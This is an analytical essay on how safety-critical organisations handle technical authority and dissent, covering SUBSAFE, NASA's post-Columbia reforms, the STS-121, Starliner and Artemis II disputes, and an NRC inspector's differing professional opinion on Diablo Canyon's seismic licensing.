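Statutes still matter for what an office is allowed to do. Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards by law in 1957, but many of the committee's functions existed only in NRC regulations, which the agency could rewrite. After Executive Order 14300 called for cutting the committee to its statutory minimum, the NRC published a rule on 17 November 2026 confining it to reviews that the agency thinks the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Naval Reactors is better protected because Congress preserved the director's whole list of duties in 1984.

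Under the new rule, the committee will no longer have to review applications to renew a plant's licence, and it will stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years. It will also lose the right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days, which was a kind of formal dissent for the committee. The commissioners can still ask it for a particular review, but they choose the questions. The NRC expects to save $16.1 million, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change puts the committee's expertise where it matters most. The committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the change.

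The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would put the order's instructions about the committee into law. If the Senate also passes it, a later president might need Congress to restore the committee's old role.

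## Technical authority in submarine safety and human spaceflight

SUBSAFE is the Navy's program to prevent flooding in submarines. Naval Reactors concentrates responsibility in one director, but SUBSAFE divides it, requiring three offices to agree before a new or overhauled submarine may operate without restrictions. NASA adopted some of the Navy's methods after the Columbia accident.

### Thresher and the SUBSAFE rules

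On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to a House committee, describes the likely sequence. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the ship lost propulsion. The crew then tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

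Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The shipyard did not check the remaining joints with ultrasound before she went to sea.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months of losing USS Thresher in April 1963. The program covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and mission success is outside SUBSAFE's scope.

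The Navy will not certify a part, however good the work is, without what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning records that workers make and sign as they do the work, such as weld forms, pressure-test results and approved departures from requirements. An inspector who finds a weld with no test record therefore does not have to show that the weld is weak, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to argue before the Challenger launch in 1986 that the seal would fail.

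A signed weld form can show that a weld meets the specification, but not that the specification is strict enough. Signed records can also be false. In 2021 the former head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to three decades of falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines.

Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, divides responsibility for submarine safety among three groups. The technical authority sets requirements and approves any waivers. It works through warrant holders, named experts who each have formal authority over one technical area. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule and must also meet the requirements. A safety and quality assurance office audits the work.

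When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three offices can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The certifying official must check that the offices have discussed and resolved any dissent. A second review follows the trials.

The offices were not wholly independent of one another in 2003. The head of undersea warfare certified overhauled submarines, and that directorate contained both the safety office and the technical representative at the presentation, so anyone from those offices who refused was opposing their own boss. But a separate engineering directorate had final authority over the requirements, so the head of undersea warfare could not relax a rule on their own authority.

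### SUBSAFE's record, and Scorpion

Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, one every three years on average. It has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. Comparing the two records overstates the program's effect, because submarines of the 1920s were primitive and SUBSAFE addresses only some causes of loss. Between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years: Cochino to fire and battery explosions, Stickleback to a collision, and Thresher. Only Thresher's loss clearly began with the kind of failure that SUBSAFE aims to prevent. If such losses had continued at a rate of one every 18 years, the chance of none in the program's first 40 years would have been about 11%.

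The survival of the submarine San Francisco is further evidence that the work matters. In January 2005 it ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought it to the surface.

Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, had no SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy had postponed the full safety work during her 1967 overhaul, partly because its shipyards were overloaded and it wanted her back at sea sooner. It limited her diving depth and kept her in service. The cause of her loss is still disputed, and Sullivan told the committee that the evidence pointed to something SUBSAFE would not have prevented. Even so, five years after Thresher the Navy was still letting the fleet's schedule determine when a submarine got its safety work, and a submarine could sail without the certificate that three offices had the power to refuse.

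By the mid-1980s the program had also weakened, although it had not lost a ship in more than twenty years. Auditors reading the records found discrepancies, several SUBSAFE components failed, and the Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of experienced submarine specialists to investigate. The group found that past success had bred complacency and that people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The Navy had set up the separate safety and quality assurance office in September 1985, as concern was growing.

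### What the Columbia board wanted

NASA and the Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002. Forty Navy staff were spending a week at Kennedy Space Center in January 2003 when Columbia launched from there on its last flight. Eighty-two seconds later, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. On 1 February, hot air entered the hole during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven crew members.

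Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers had come to see it mainly as a repair problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers stopped the effort to get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traced this partly to how NASA had organised the shuttle program. The program controlled the schedule, the technical requirements and the waivers, so a manager who was behind schedule could waive the requirement causing the delay. The safety staff also depended on the program for much of their funding.

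CAIB recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be responsible for the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to classify anomalies may have mattered as much as the power over waivers, because once the program had accepted foam strikes as normal, nobody needed a waiver to fly with them.

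In January 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the Independent Technical Authority. As the Navy did, he gave warrants to named experts, who answered to him on technical requirements instead of to the program. The arrangement lasted about a year. The warrant holders were few, and their authority cut across that of the NASA centers, such as Johnson and Marshall, where most engineers and their supervisors worked. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, wanted the centers' engineering departments to hold the authority. This change gave the people responsible for a decision more engineers to call on. It also made the authority less independent of the programs than CAIB had wanted, since a center's director has an interest in the programs that bring the center work.

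### NASA's three authorities

NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents them as the agency's response to CAIB's recommendation. The engineering line runs from a project's chief engineer through the program's chief engineer and the center's engineering director to the center's director, and then to the administrator. Project and program managers report through the headquarters directorate that funds the mission, in a separate line that meets the engineering line at the top of the agency.

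The National Academies reported in *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) that NASA funds the technical authorities separately from programs and projects. Below headquarters, though, technical authority and line management can still overlap. At NASA's Ames center in California, the chief medical officer gets technical authority from headquarters but reports to the center's safety director as a line manager. In the *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), which concluded an internal review of the arrangement, NASA's senior managers kept the structure unchanged.

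When an engineer wants a waiver from a safety requirement, the relevant technical authority must handle the request. If the authorities disagree, they must settle the matter before giving a program binding instructions. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* also requires one named person to be responsible, on nearly the same reasoning that Rickover used at Naval Reactors. A program manager therefore gets a single answer, but may not hear a minority view among the technical experts unless its holder files a dissent.

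### Agree, support or appeal

Under NASA's program management rules, staff asked to accept a decision can agree, disagree but be willing to support it fully, or disagree and raise a formal dissent, which takes the disagreement to higher managers. The NASA seminar *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person judges is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher managers to review. The technical authorities guide each case through the process.

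If there is time, the two sides write up the dispute together, setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The paper goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also notified. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and write it up later. Managers must record their decision and send it to the dissenter, who can appeal level by level up to the administrator.

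NASA's requirement for a joint paper is a strength because it makes clear what the disagreement is about before anyone rules on it. NASA also moves the dispute to a more senior manager at once, while the NRC normally leaves the first ruling to the office whose position is in dispute. But NASA does not promise a panel of experts with no stake in the answer. It relies on the technical authorities for independent judgement, so an engineer whose own technical authority disagrees may have little support.

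The middle choice, "disagree but support," is hard to interpret when people later review a case. The objector may have weighed the other side and found the decision reasonable, or may have expected to lose and wanted to keep a good relationship with the boss, and the paperwork looks the same either way.

NASA also differs from SUBSAFE in what happens while people argue.

| | SUBSAFE | NASA |
| --- | --- | --- |
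| Who sets technical requirements | Navy engineering directorate and its warrant holders | Technical authorities for engineering, safety and medicine |
| What an objector can point to | A missing or failed record | A record, a risk rating or a judgement |
| During a dispute | Certification stops | The manager may go ahead at risk, after informing the level above |
| Who makes the final decision | Certifying official, with all three offices agreeing | Administrator, if the dispute gets that far |

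NASA renamed its "dissenting opinion" process "formal dissent" in a memo (NASA, 2020). According to a NASA training presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, dissent had often led to safer missions, but in some notable cases it had not reached the right decision-makers. Appeals go no higher than the administrator, so they cannot overturn White House policy. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees publicly protested cuts dictated by the White House by sending the interim administrator a letter of formal dissent, as Daleo reported in Flying magazine.

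### A launch over two "no-go" votes

In 2006 NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery on STS-121, the second flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam had come off the fuel tank. Engineers removed the ramp it came from but left the smaller ice-frost ramps, which were made of foam and covered the brackets that held pipes to the outside of the tank. These ramps kept ice from forming, but cracks inside the thick foam could make pieces break away.

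The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds. In computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and might do fatal damage to the shuttle if one struck at the worst time and place. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers could not prove larger pieces were impossible. They built a new ramp, but it shed more foam in the wind tunnel than the old one. Griffin and his managers therefore decided to fly the old design for a few missions while engineers tried again.

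NASA classified the hazard as "probable/catastrophic", and no shuttle had flown before with a system formally in that category. At the flight readiness review in June, Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both refused to approve the launch. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) names other objectors, including a propulsion engineering group, drawn from three NASA centers, that thought a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

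Scolese and O'Connor crossed out the words saying that they concurred on the certificate that senior managers sign before a launch (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but would not appeal because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station. O'Connor wrote much the same and added that he concurred with proceeding.

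O'Connor said he had refused partly to make sure that Griffin would decide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. He told reporters that the shuttle program should not accept a risk rated unacceptable, but that the administrator could (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). Griffin had attended the review and accepted the risk there, so the official who would have heard an appeal had already decided.

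Griffin disagreed with the engineers about a technical question and about how much risk to accept. He thought they had rated the hazard too high. He also thought that even a severe strike would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, and that the risk of losing the vehicle, but not the crew, was worth taking to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010. He said he would want to end the shuttle program if it had another major accident.

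The plan to protect the crew was less secure than it sounded. Up to nine people would have had to live on the station until rescuers arrived. The rescue shuttle would have carried the same ramps because engineers had no time to redesign them. O'Connor admitted that NASA would need a serious discussion before launching it, but he thought a mix of shuttle and Russian Soyuz flights could bring the crew home. The danger to the crew was smaller than the danger to Discovery, but the two risks were connected.

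### What Discovery's safe return proved

Discovery took off on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. Neither O'Connor nor Scolese had predicted a disaster on that flight, so its safe return does not show that Griffin was right and they were wrong.

The rating was ambiguous. Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, took "probable" to cover the remaining 17 flights, but five days later, in his article on the votes, he took it to cover about 100. If "probable" means a 50% chance of losing a shuttle over the whole period, the risk per flight is about 4% over 17 flights and about 0.7% over 100.

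Suppose someone thinks the engineers' estimate of a 4% risk per flight and a more optimistic estimate of 0.1% are equally likely to be right. The table shows how much different results should change that person's mind.

| Result | Chance if the risk is 4% | Chance if the risk is 0.1% | Probability that the engineers were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the launch | | | 50% |
| One safe flight | 96% | 99.9% | 49% |
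| 17 safe flights, same design | 50% | 98% | 34% |
| Shuttle lost on the first flight | 4% | 0.1% | 98% |

One safe flight is almost no evidence against the dissent, while a disaster would have been strong evidence for it, though it could also have been bad luck. Seventeen safe flights would have been stronger evidence than one, but NASA did not plan to fly the old ramps that often. Engineers learn faster from the foam than from whether the crew came home, because the size and path of each piece show how close it came to a strike.

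The dissent moved the decision to the administrator, put the reason for refusing in writing, and made NASA explain publicly why it was launching anyway. These were improvements on the Challenger launch, when Mulloy and Reinartz did not tell the program manager about the engineers' objection. Scolese said everyone had been free to speak. Because both dissenters supported the launch in the end, STS-121 did not show whether NASA would protect an official who kept objecting.

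### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner was a harder test of that question, because the dispute was about returning a crew already in space. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the space station, so that it would have two ways of getting there. On 5 June 2024 Starliner took off with Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams on its first crewed flight. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control. They docked after recovering four of the thrusters.

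Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and ground tests before the first flight had shown that they might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, according to its investigation report, which The Space Review's *We failed them* describes. For 41 months of a five-year period before the launch, the program was within six months of a planned launch date, which left little time for long investigations.

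Wilmore and Williams expected to stay for a week or two. While Starliner remained at the station, engineers tested thrusters on the ground and argued about whether the astronauts should return in it. By August, Boeing's managers believed they understood the faults and that Starliner could bring the crew back safely. NASA's managers disagreed and kept the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could return them in March 2025.

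The cautious side won, but investigators, who interviewed 66 people, found that the process had worked badly. NASA's technical authorities felt that the commercial crew program undervalued or ignored their advice, according to the passage of the report that Roberto (2026) quotes. Someone above the program had to step in to get more analysis done before the decision. People thought that the program's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. Some felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe when Boeing should have been proving it safe, the same reversal that Lund had described after Challenger.

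Several people described shouting. One stopped speaking up because they expected managers to dismiss them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Another said there was no clear way to resolve conflicts between the teams, Roulette reported for Reuters. NASA's dissent rule had described a way to do so for more than fifteen years, but a written process does little if people do not know who makes the final decision.

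That was also the main criticism from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that advises NASA. It thought NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after docking, which would have made the agency's safety office responsible for the investigation. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said that without the declaration it was unclear for too long who owned the risk. Wattles (2026) reported for CNN in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA instead first let the commercial crew program investigate itself.

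The interviews show how people felt, and NASA removed many technical details from the public report at Boeing's request. But Jared Isaacman did not commission the report to criticise his predecessors, because the investigators finished in November 2025, a month before the Senate confirmed him as administrator. When he released it in February 2026, he declared a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, as the report had recommended. NASA admitted that its wish for two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

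Data from the empty capsule's return in September 2024 supported the people who had argued against putting astronauts on it. The capsule landed safely, which on its own would suggest that Boeing's managers were right, but a thruster on the crew module failed during the return. The investigators concluded that losing the one remaining thruster for that direction of movement would have killed anyone aboard.

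Delay was also far less serious than losing two lives would have been. Starliner was docked at a station with food and air, SpaceX had another capsule, and the agency could spend weeks testing thrusters. The objectors had much less leverage before the launch, when waiting meant another postponement for a program already years late.

NASA's inspector general warned in a June 2026 audit that the helium leaks and thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner were still unresolved in March (*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, 2026). NASA now plans an uncrewed flight first and will not put astronauts aboard until 2028 (Fortune, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission*, 2026).

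### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision over Orion, the capsule it built to take astronauts around the Moon. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, charred material broke off the heat shield in more than 100 places. Engineers had expected the shield to wear away, but not in chunks. The shield for Artemis II, the first Orion flight with a crew, was already attached to its capsule.

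In December 2024 NASA announced that it had found the cause of the damage to Orion's heat shield. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and dipped again. Gas had built up inside shield material that was not porous enough to let it escape, and the pressure cracked the outer layer. NASA kept the shield for Artemis II but changed the re-entry path to shorten the period in which gas could build up. An independent team reviewed the findings and agreed on the cause.

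Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields as an engineer, objected publicly. He argued that NASA understood too little about how the cracks formed and grew to trust its predictions for a different flight path. Isaacman met critics and NASA's engineers in January 2026 and said he had full confidence in the shield.

The two sides had less common ground than those in the STS-121 dispute. O'Connor, Scolese and Griffin had agreed that foam would come off, and that the crew would probably have a refuge if it did serious damage. Camarda disputed whether NASA's explanation was good enough to calculate the risk at all, and a crew returning from the Moon has no station to wait in. The administrator had to decide which experts to believe about the size of the risk before deciding whether to accept it. The technical authorities could advise him, but they had already backed the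 explanation that Camarda disputed.

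## The Diablo Canyon seismic dissent

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California, where he was based full-time. He accepted the other side's science but argued that the NRC was applying the wrong rule to it, whereas Charles Camarda disputed NASA's account of what had damaged Orion's heat shield. Peck filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a DPO in 2013, and the NRC rejected both. Others have since carried on a separate argument about the earthquakes themselves.

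### Two earthquake standards for one plant

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) owns Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant with two reactors on the coast near San Luis Obispo. The plant's licensing basis includes a safe shutdown earthquake, the strongest shaking engineers expect from nearby faults. The equipment that shuts down each reactor, cools it and holds in radioactive material must still work after that earthquake. Engineers describe the shaking by its peak ground acceleration, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity.

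PG&E first considered a magnitude 7.25 earthquake on a fault 20 miles away and a magnitude 6.75 aftershock of a large San Andreas earthquake. These gave a ground acceleration of about 0.2 g, which PG&E doubled to 0.4 g. The NRC accepted this "double design earthquake" as the plant's safe shutdown earthquake, according to Peck's *Differing Professional Opinion* (2013).

During construction, oil company geologists found the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore. PG&E argued that the rules did not require it to account for the fault, and the NRC disagreed. They compromised by leaving the safe shutdown earthquake at 0.4 g and having PG&E prepare a separate study, the Hosgri evaluation. The study had to show that the reactors could shut down safely after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the fault, which would shake the site at 0.75 g. The NRC let PG&E use different methods and assumptions in the study,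 most of them less strict.

In one supplement to its safety review, the NRC called the Hosgri earthquake the safe shutdown earthquake, but it later agreed to keep the 0.4 g earthquake as the safe shutdown earthquake, according to a 2011 paper by the plant's resident inspectors that the agency released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*. PG&E's licence also required it to restudy the local faults. It finished this Long Term Seismic Program in 1988, and the NRC accepted the results in 1991 without changing either seismic standard.

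### The Shoreline fault

In November 2008 PG&E reported to the NRC a line of small earthquakes about a mile offshore, along what is now called the Shoreline fault. The NRC wrote to PG&E in April 2009 that the existing licensing basis covered the new fault. Peck said he later learned that the official who wrote this had relied on unverified statements from PG&E. A year after its first report, PG&E estimated that the fault was only 300 metres from the plant's seawater intake and 600 metres from the main buildings.

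PG&E had compared the new shaking with its Long Term Seismic Program, which was not part of the design basis. In September 2010 the resident inspectors pointed out that the shaking exceeded the 0.4 g standard. Managers at the NRC's regional office would not let them record the problem as unresolved in an inspection report, though one manager asked PG&E to assess it. PG&E declined in December. According to Peck, PG&E's staff indicated that the shaking was too strong for the equipment to pass an assessment using the safe shutdown methods.

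PG&E reported the results for three local faults in January 2011.

| Earthquake | Peak ground acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| Double design earthquake (the safe shutdown earthquake) | 0.40 g |
| Los Osos fault | 0.60 g |
| Shoreline fault | 0.62 g |
| San Luis Bay fault | 0.70 g |
| Hosgri fault | 0.75 g |

The figures for the three local faults are 84th-percentile estimates, so PG&E expected about one in six such earthquakes to shake the site harder. All three figures exceed the safe shutdown earthquake by at least 50 percent but are below the Hosgri figure. On its web page *Diablo Canyon Power Plant seismic safety reports*, PG&E says the 2011 study showed that a credible maximum earthquake would not exceed the plant's design basis. That is true only if the design basis includes the Hosgri evaluation. Peck's non-concurrence had counted Hosgri among the plant's three design-basis earthquakes,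 so PG&E's wording was defensible. The dispute was whether the Hosgri evaluation could replace the safe shutdown analysis for other faults.

The NRC at first agreed with its inspectors, concluding in August 2011 that PG&E had to compare the new shaking with all three design earthquakes (0.2 g, 0.4 g and Hosgri). PG&E answered that the equipment would work because the new shaking was weaker than Hosgri's, and it asked the NRC to make Hosgri the safe shutdown earthquake. At the NRC's request, PG&E then sent 320 pages listing where the Hosgri methods departed from the agency's review standards. Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a group critical of the NRC, wrote that the agency had urged PG&E to ask for the change.

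The NRC changed its position in October 2012. Its own calculations showed that the Shoreline fault would shake the plant no harder than the Hosgri earthquake, and it told PG&E to add the fault to the plant's safety report as a "lesser included case" of the Hosgri evaluation. PG&E withdrew its request the same month at the agency's prompting. The NRC had not accepted the request for review because the request did not meet the minimum standard.

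### Peck's argument

Peck's non-concurrence of January 2012 concerned a draft inspection report that accepted PG&E's assessment of its equipment. Peck wanted the NRC to cite PG&E for an inadequate assessment. The NRC instead cited PG&E for not having made an assessment when the new information first appeared, and accepted the one PG&E had since produced. A member of Congress asked for a copy of the non-concurrence at a hearing in December 2013, and Macfarlane (2014), then the NRC's chairman, sent her one.

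The NRC reassigned Peck in September 2012, and he became an instructor at the agency. In July 2013 he filed the DPO, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The plant's safety equipment must withstand the strongest earthquake from any fault within 75 miles. The NRC made an exception for the Hosgri fault only.
2. PG&E found that three other nearby faults could shake the plant harder than the 0.4 g it had allowed for.
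3. The plant was therefore running outside the safety analysis that the NRC had approved.
4. In that situation, the owner must show that the equipment is "operable", meaning that it can still do everything the licensing basis requires of it. The owner may use other methods, but they must not exaggerate how well the equipment would perform.
5. The Hosgri evaluation could not show this. It covered only the equipment needed for one way of shutting down, and for some parts it predicted smaller loads than the safe shutdown analysis did.
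6. Applying the Hosgri evaluation to other faults would change the licence, which required an amendment.
7. PG&E therefore had to shut down both reactors until it proved that the equipment would work or the NRC granted an amendment or exemption.

PG&E itself had supplied the evidence for step 2, so the dispute was mainly about steps 4 to 6. Step 6 was Peck's strongest point. The NRC had refused to review PG&E's request to make the Hosgri evaluation the plant's standard, yet it relied on the same evaluation to let the plant run. The best defence of the NRC's position is that a permanent change to a licence should meet a stricter test than a provisional judgement that equipment will probably work. But the NRC's instruction to PG&E to write the Shoreline fault into its safety report under the Hosgri evaluation was not provisional.

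Peck wrote in the non-concurrence that finding equipment inoperable does not necessarily mean that it is unsafe. He noted no immediate or significant safety issue, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*. He worried that running the plant outside its design basis reduced safety margins, and that other plant owners would follow the precedent when they found problems.

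When the NRC's program manager suggested a panel member with seismic skills, Peck replied that the DPO was "really not about seismic technical issues". He had assumed that every seismic calculation was correct, and said the same question could arise over flooding or reactor cooling. He also told the panel that the NRC could have resolved many of the issues by approving PG&E's request to amend the licence. Approval would not have made the plant physically stronger, so he was chiefly contesting how the NRC had made its decision. The procedure still mattered in practice, because an amendment would have required the agency to justify the change formally and would have let members of the public ask for a hearing.

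### How a weaker earthquake can produce larger loads

The safe shutdown analysis and the Hosgri evaluation gave different answers partly because they used different damping values. Damping is the energy absorbed by friction in the joints and materials of a building and its pipes as they vibrate in an earthquake. Engineers express it as a percentage of the minimum needed to keep an object from swinging back and forth. The less damping they assume, the more violently the object shakes in the calculation.

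The 2011 inspectors' paper lists the values PG&E used.

| Component | Safe shutdown analysis | Hosgri evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vital pipes | 0.5% | 3% |
| Reactor coolant loop | 1% | 4% |
| Welded steel structures | 1% | 4% |
| Bolted steel structures | 2% | 7% |
| Containment building | 5% | 7% |

If the ground shakes steadily at an object's natural frequency, the object's motion is larger than the ground's by a factor of

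1 / (2 × damping)

Under steady shaking at its natural frequency, a pipe with 0.5% damping would amplify the motion 100 times, and one with 3% damping about 17 times. Earthquakes are too short and irregular to produce such a large difference. On the standard curves the inspectors used, a 1 g earthquake makes an object that naturally vibrates 3.3 times a second reach about 125 inches per second with 0.5% damping and 55 with 10%.

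The load on a component is roughly the ground acceleration multiplied by the amplification. The Hosgri earthquake's ground acceleration is 0.75 g, about 1.9 times the safe shutdown earthquake's 0.4 g. The weaker earthquake therefore gives the larger load wherever its assumptions lead to more than 1.9 times as much amplification. PG&E had calculated stronger shaking for the weaker earthquake 88 feet up in the containment building, where the fan coolers that operate after an accident are located.

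PG&E's safe shutdown analysis of the reactor coolant system also combined the earthquake loads with the loads from a main pipe break, but its Hosgri evaluation did not. The calculated shear force on one weld in a replacement reactor head was 6,332 pounds in the safe shutdown analysis and 4,431 pounds in the Hosgri evaluation.

Peck's DPO uses a made-up pipe weld to show what he wanted PG&E to check. The safe shutdown analysis gives the weld a bending load of 120,000 pound-inches, and the engineering code allows 200,000. If the whole load comes from the earthquake and grows in proportion to the ground acceleration, the Los Osos fault would raise it to 180,000 and the Shoreline fault to 186,000, both within the limit. The San Luis Bay fault would raise it to 210,000, and the weld would fail. The number of real components that would have failed depends on their margins, and the inspectors had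 reason to think that some were thin. When the designer of the replacement reactor head corrected damping values that had been set too high, some parts exceeded the code limits. They passed only after the designer switched to another method of calculation.

NRC staff had a good reason for not repeating the safe shutdown analysis with the new ground motions. They argued that damping and ground motion should be chosen together. The original analysis combined a fairly mild earthquake with pessimistic damping, and using the new, stronger shaking in it would give a result that was "not technically justified". Damping also depends on how far a structure bends, so a value suited to mild shaking may be too low for violent shaking. Peck accepted that the Hosgri methods fitted the new ground motions better, but he thought this was a reason to amend the licence.

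The two sides therefore agreed about most of the science. The managers asked whether the equipment would survive an earthquake, while Peck asked whether PG&E had proved that it would in the way the licence required. The two questions overlapped for equipment that the Hosgri evaluation left out and for an earthquake combined with a broken pipe, because there a comparison with the Hosgri ground motion proved little about safety either.

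### The panel, the appeal and the publicity

The NRC accepted the DPO on 31 July 2013 and appointed three panel members on 3 September. Peck had warned of a conflict of interest. A seismologist who had done much to shape the NRC's position worked in the same division as one proposed member, and later as another who did join the panel. Peck said she had also made allegations about him to the inspector general, and that he had been cleared. He accepted the panel on the understanding that she would not contribute to it.

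At the time, the NRC aimed to decide a DPO within 120 calendar days. This one took 302, after four extensions that the agency attributed to a government shutdown, holidays, an illness, waiting for information from PG&E and the complexity of the issue. Eric Leeds, head of the office whose position Peck was challenging, ruled on 29 May 2014. Peck appealed on 23 June, and the executive director turned him down on 9 September. The reactors did not have to shut down during the 13-month case.

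The Associated Press had reported on the DPO on 25 August. According to Greentech Media's *PGE Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant is Earthquake Safe Despite Newly Detected*, the AP article said that Peck did not call the plant unsafe but thought nobody knew whether key equipment could withstand the shaking. The Committee to Bridge the Gap complained that the NRC had delayed acting on the DPO for a year and rejected it only after the press found out. The complaint about delay is fair, but Leeds had ruled three months before the article appeared, and the appeal took 77 days, within the goal of 50 to 80. Publicity may have hastened the release of the case file, which NRC staff asked colleagues to publish "urgently".

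The panel thought the DPO did not reveal a significant immediate concern, according to *Solid Ground*, a September 2014 article in the local newspaper New Times. The panel called the plant's seismic licensing history "long, complex and unique", credited Peck with exposing ambiguities in the licence, and thought the staff had followed appropriate processes. It attributed the disagreement to a lack of formal guidance on new information about natural hazards, which had led people to interpret the rules differently.

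The panel looked to a future review that the NRC had ordered after the Fukushima disaster. In March 2012 the agency had told all US plants to recalculate their earthquake hazard, and PG&E's answer was due in 2015. Peck had objected to this solution in his DPO because the new calculation would estimate how often each level of shaking was likely, whereas Diablo Canyon's licence required the equipment to work on the assumption that the earthquake happened. NRC policy did not allow probabilities in that kind of assessment.

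Peck's comments afterwards were mixed. He wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (2014), dated 15 September, that the agency had carefully considered his recommendations. He said that he had "apparently" misapplied the licence requirements but was "still not 100 percent convinced" that the NRC was right, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014). He was blunter with New Times, saying that the agency had told him he was wrong without explaining why, and had not addressed the issues.

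The DPO settled that the NRC would not shut the plant down and that its managers would treat the Hosgri evaluation as a valid test for the other faults. An NRC official wrote that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method". That is a reasonable view of the engineering, but it does not answer Peck's claim that the licence allowed only one method until the NRC amended it. The panel had also pointed to missing guidance, but Peck thought the ordinary rules for any plant outside its safety analysis already covered the case.

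Peck seems to have been right that the NRC should have ruled formally on the change. The agency had agreed with part of his reading in 2011, and PG&E had thought an amendment was needed. His case for an immediate shutdown was weaker, because he reported no urgent danger and the NRC had sound reasons to expect most of the equipment to survive. Conflicting statements in the licensing record also make it hard to say that the managers clearly broke a rule.

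### The dispute over the earthquakes

Peck accepted PG&E's earthquake figures, but some geologists did not. A 2006 California law led to new seismic studies at the plant. The state's utilities regulator approved the money and set up a panel of outside specialists to review the studies, according to CPUC's *Diablo Canyon Independent Peer Review Panel (IPRP)*. The panel is separate from the NRC and draws on state bodies such as the California Geological Survey and on the local county.

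PG&E published the studies on 10 September 2014, within an hour of the NRC's announcement about Peck. The company had concluded that the Shoreline fault was longer than previously thought and that the largest likely Hosgri earthquake was magnitude 7.3, up from 7.1 but below the 7.5 the plant was supposed to withstand. It calculated that even if the Shoreline and Hosgri faults broke together, the shaking would stay within the levels it had analysed in 1977 and 1991.

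According to a 2013 internal email, the state's panel was supposed to have two months to examine the studies before publication. PG&E said it had meant to provide a draft but decided to hand over the finished report instead of incomplete pieces. John Geesman, a lawyer for the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, which opposes the plant, called the report propaganda timed to counter Peck. Jeanne Hardebeck, a US Geological Survey scientist often credited with finding the Shoreline fault, said the studies had improved understanding of the area but had not ruled out another fault beneath the Irish Hills, next to the plant.

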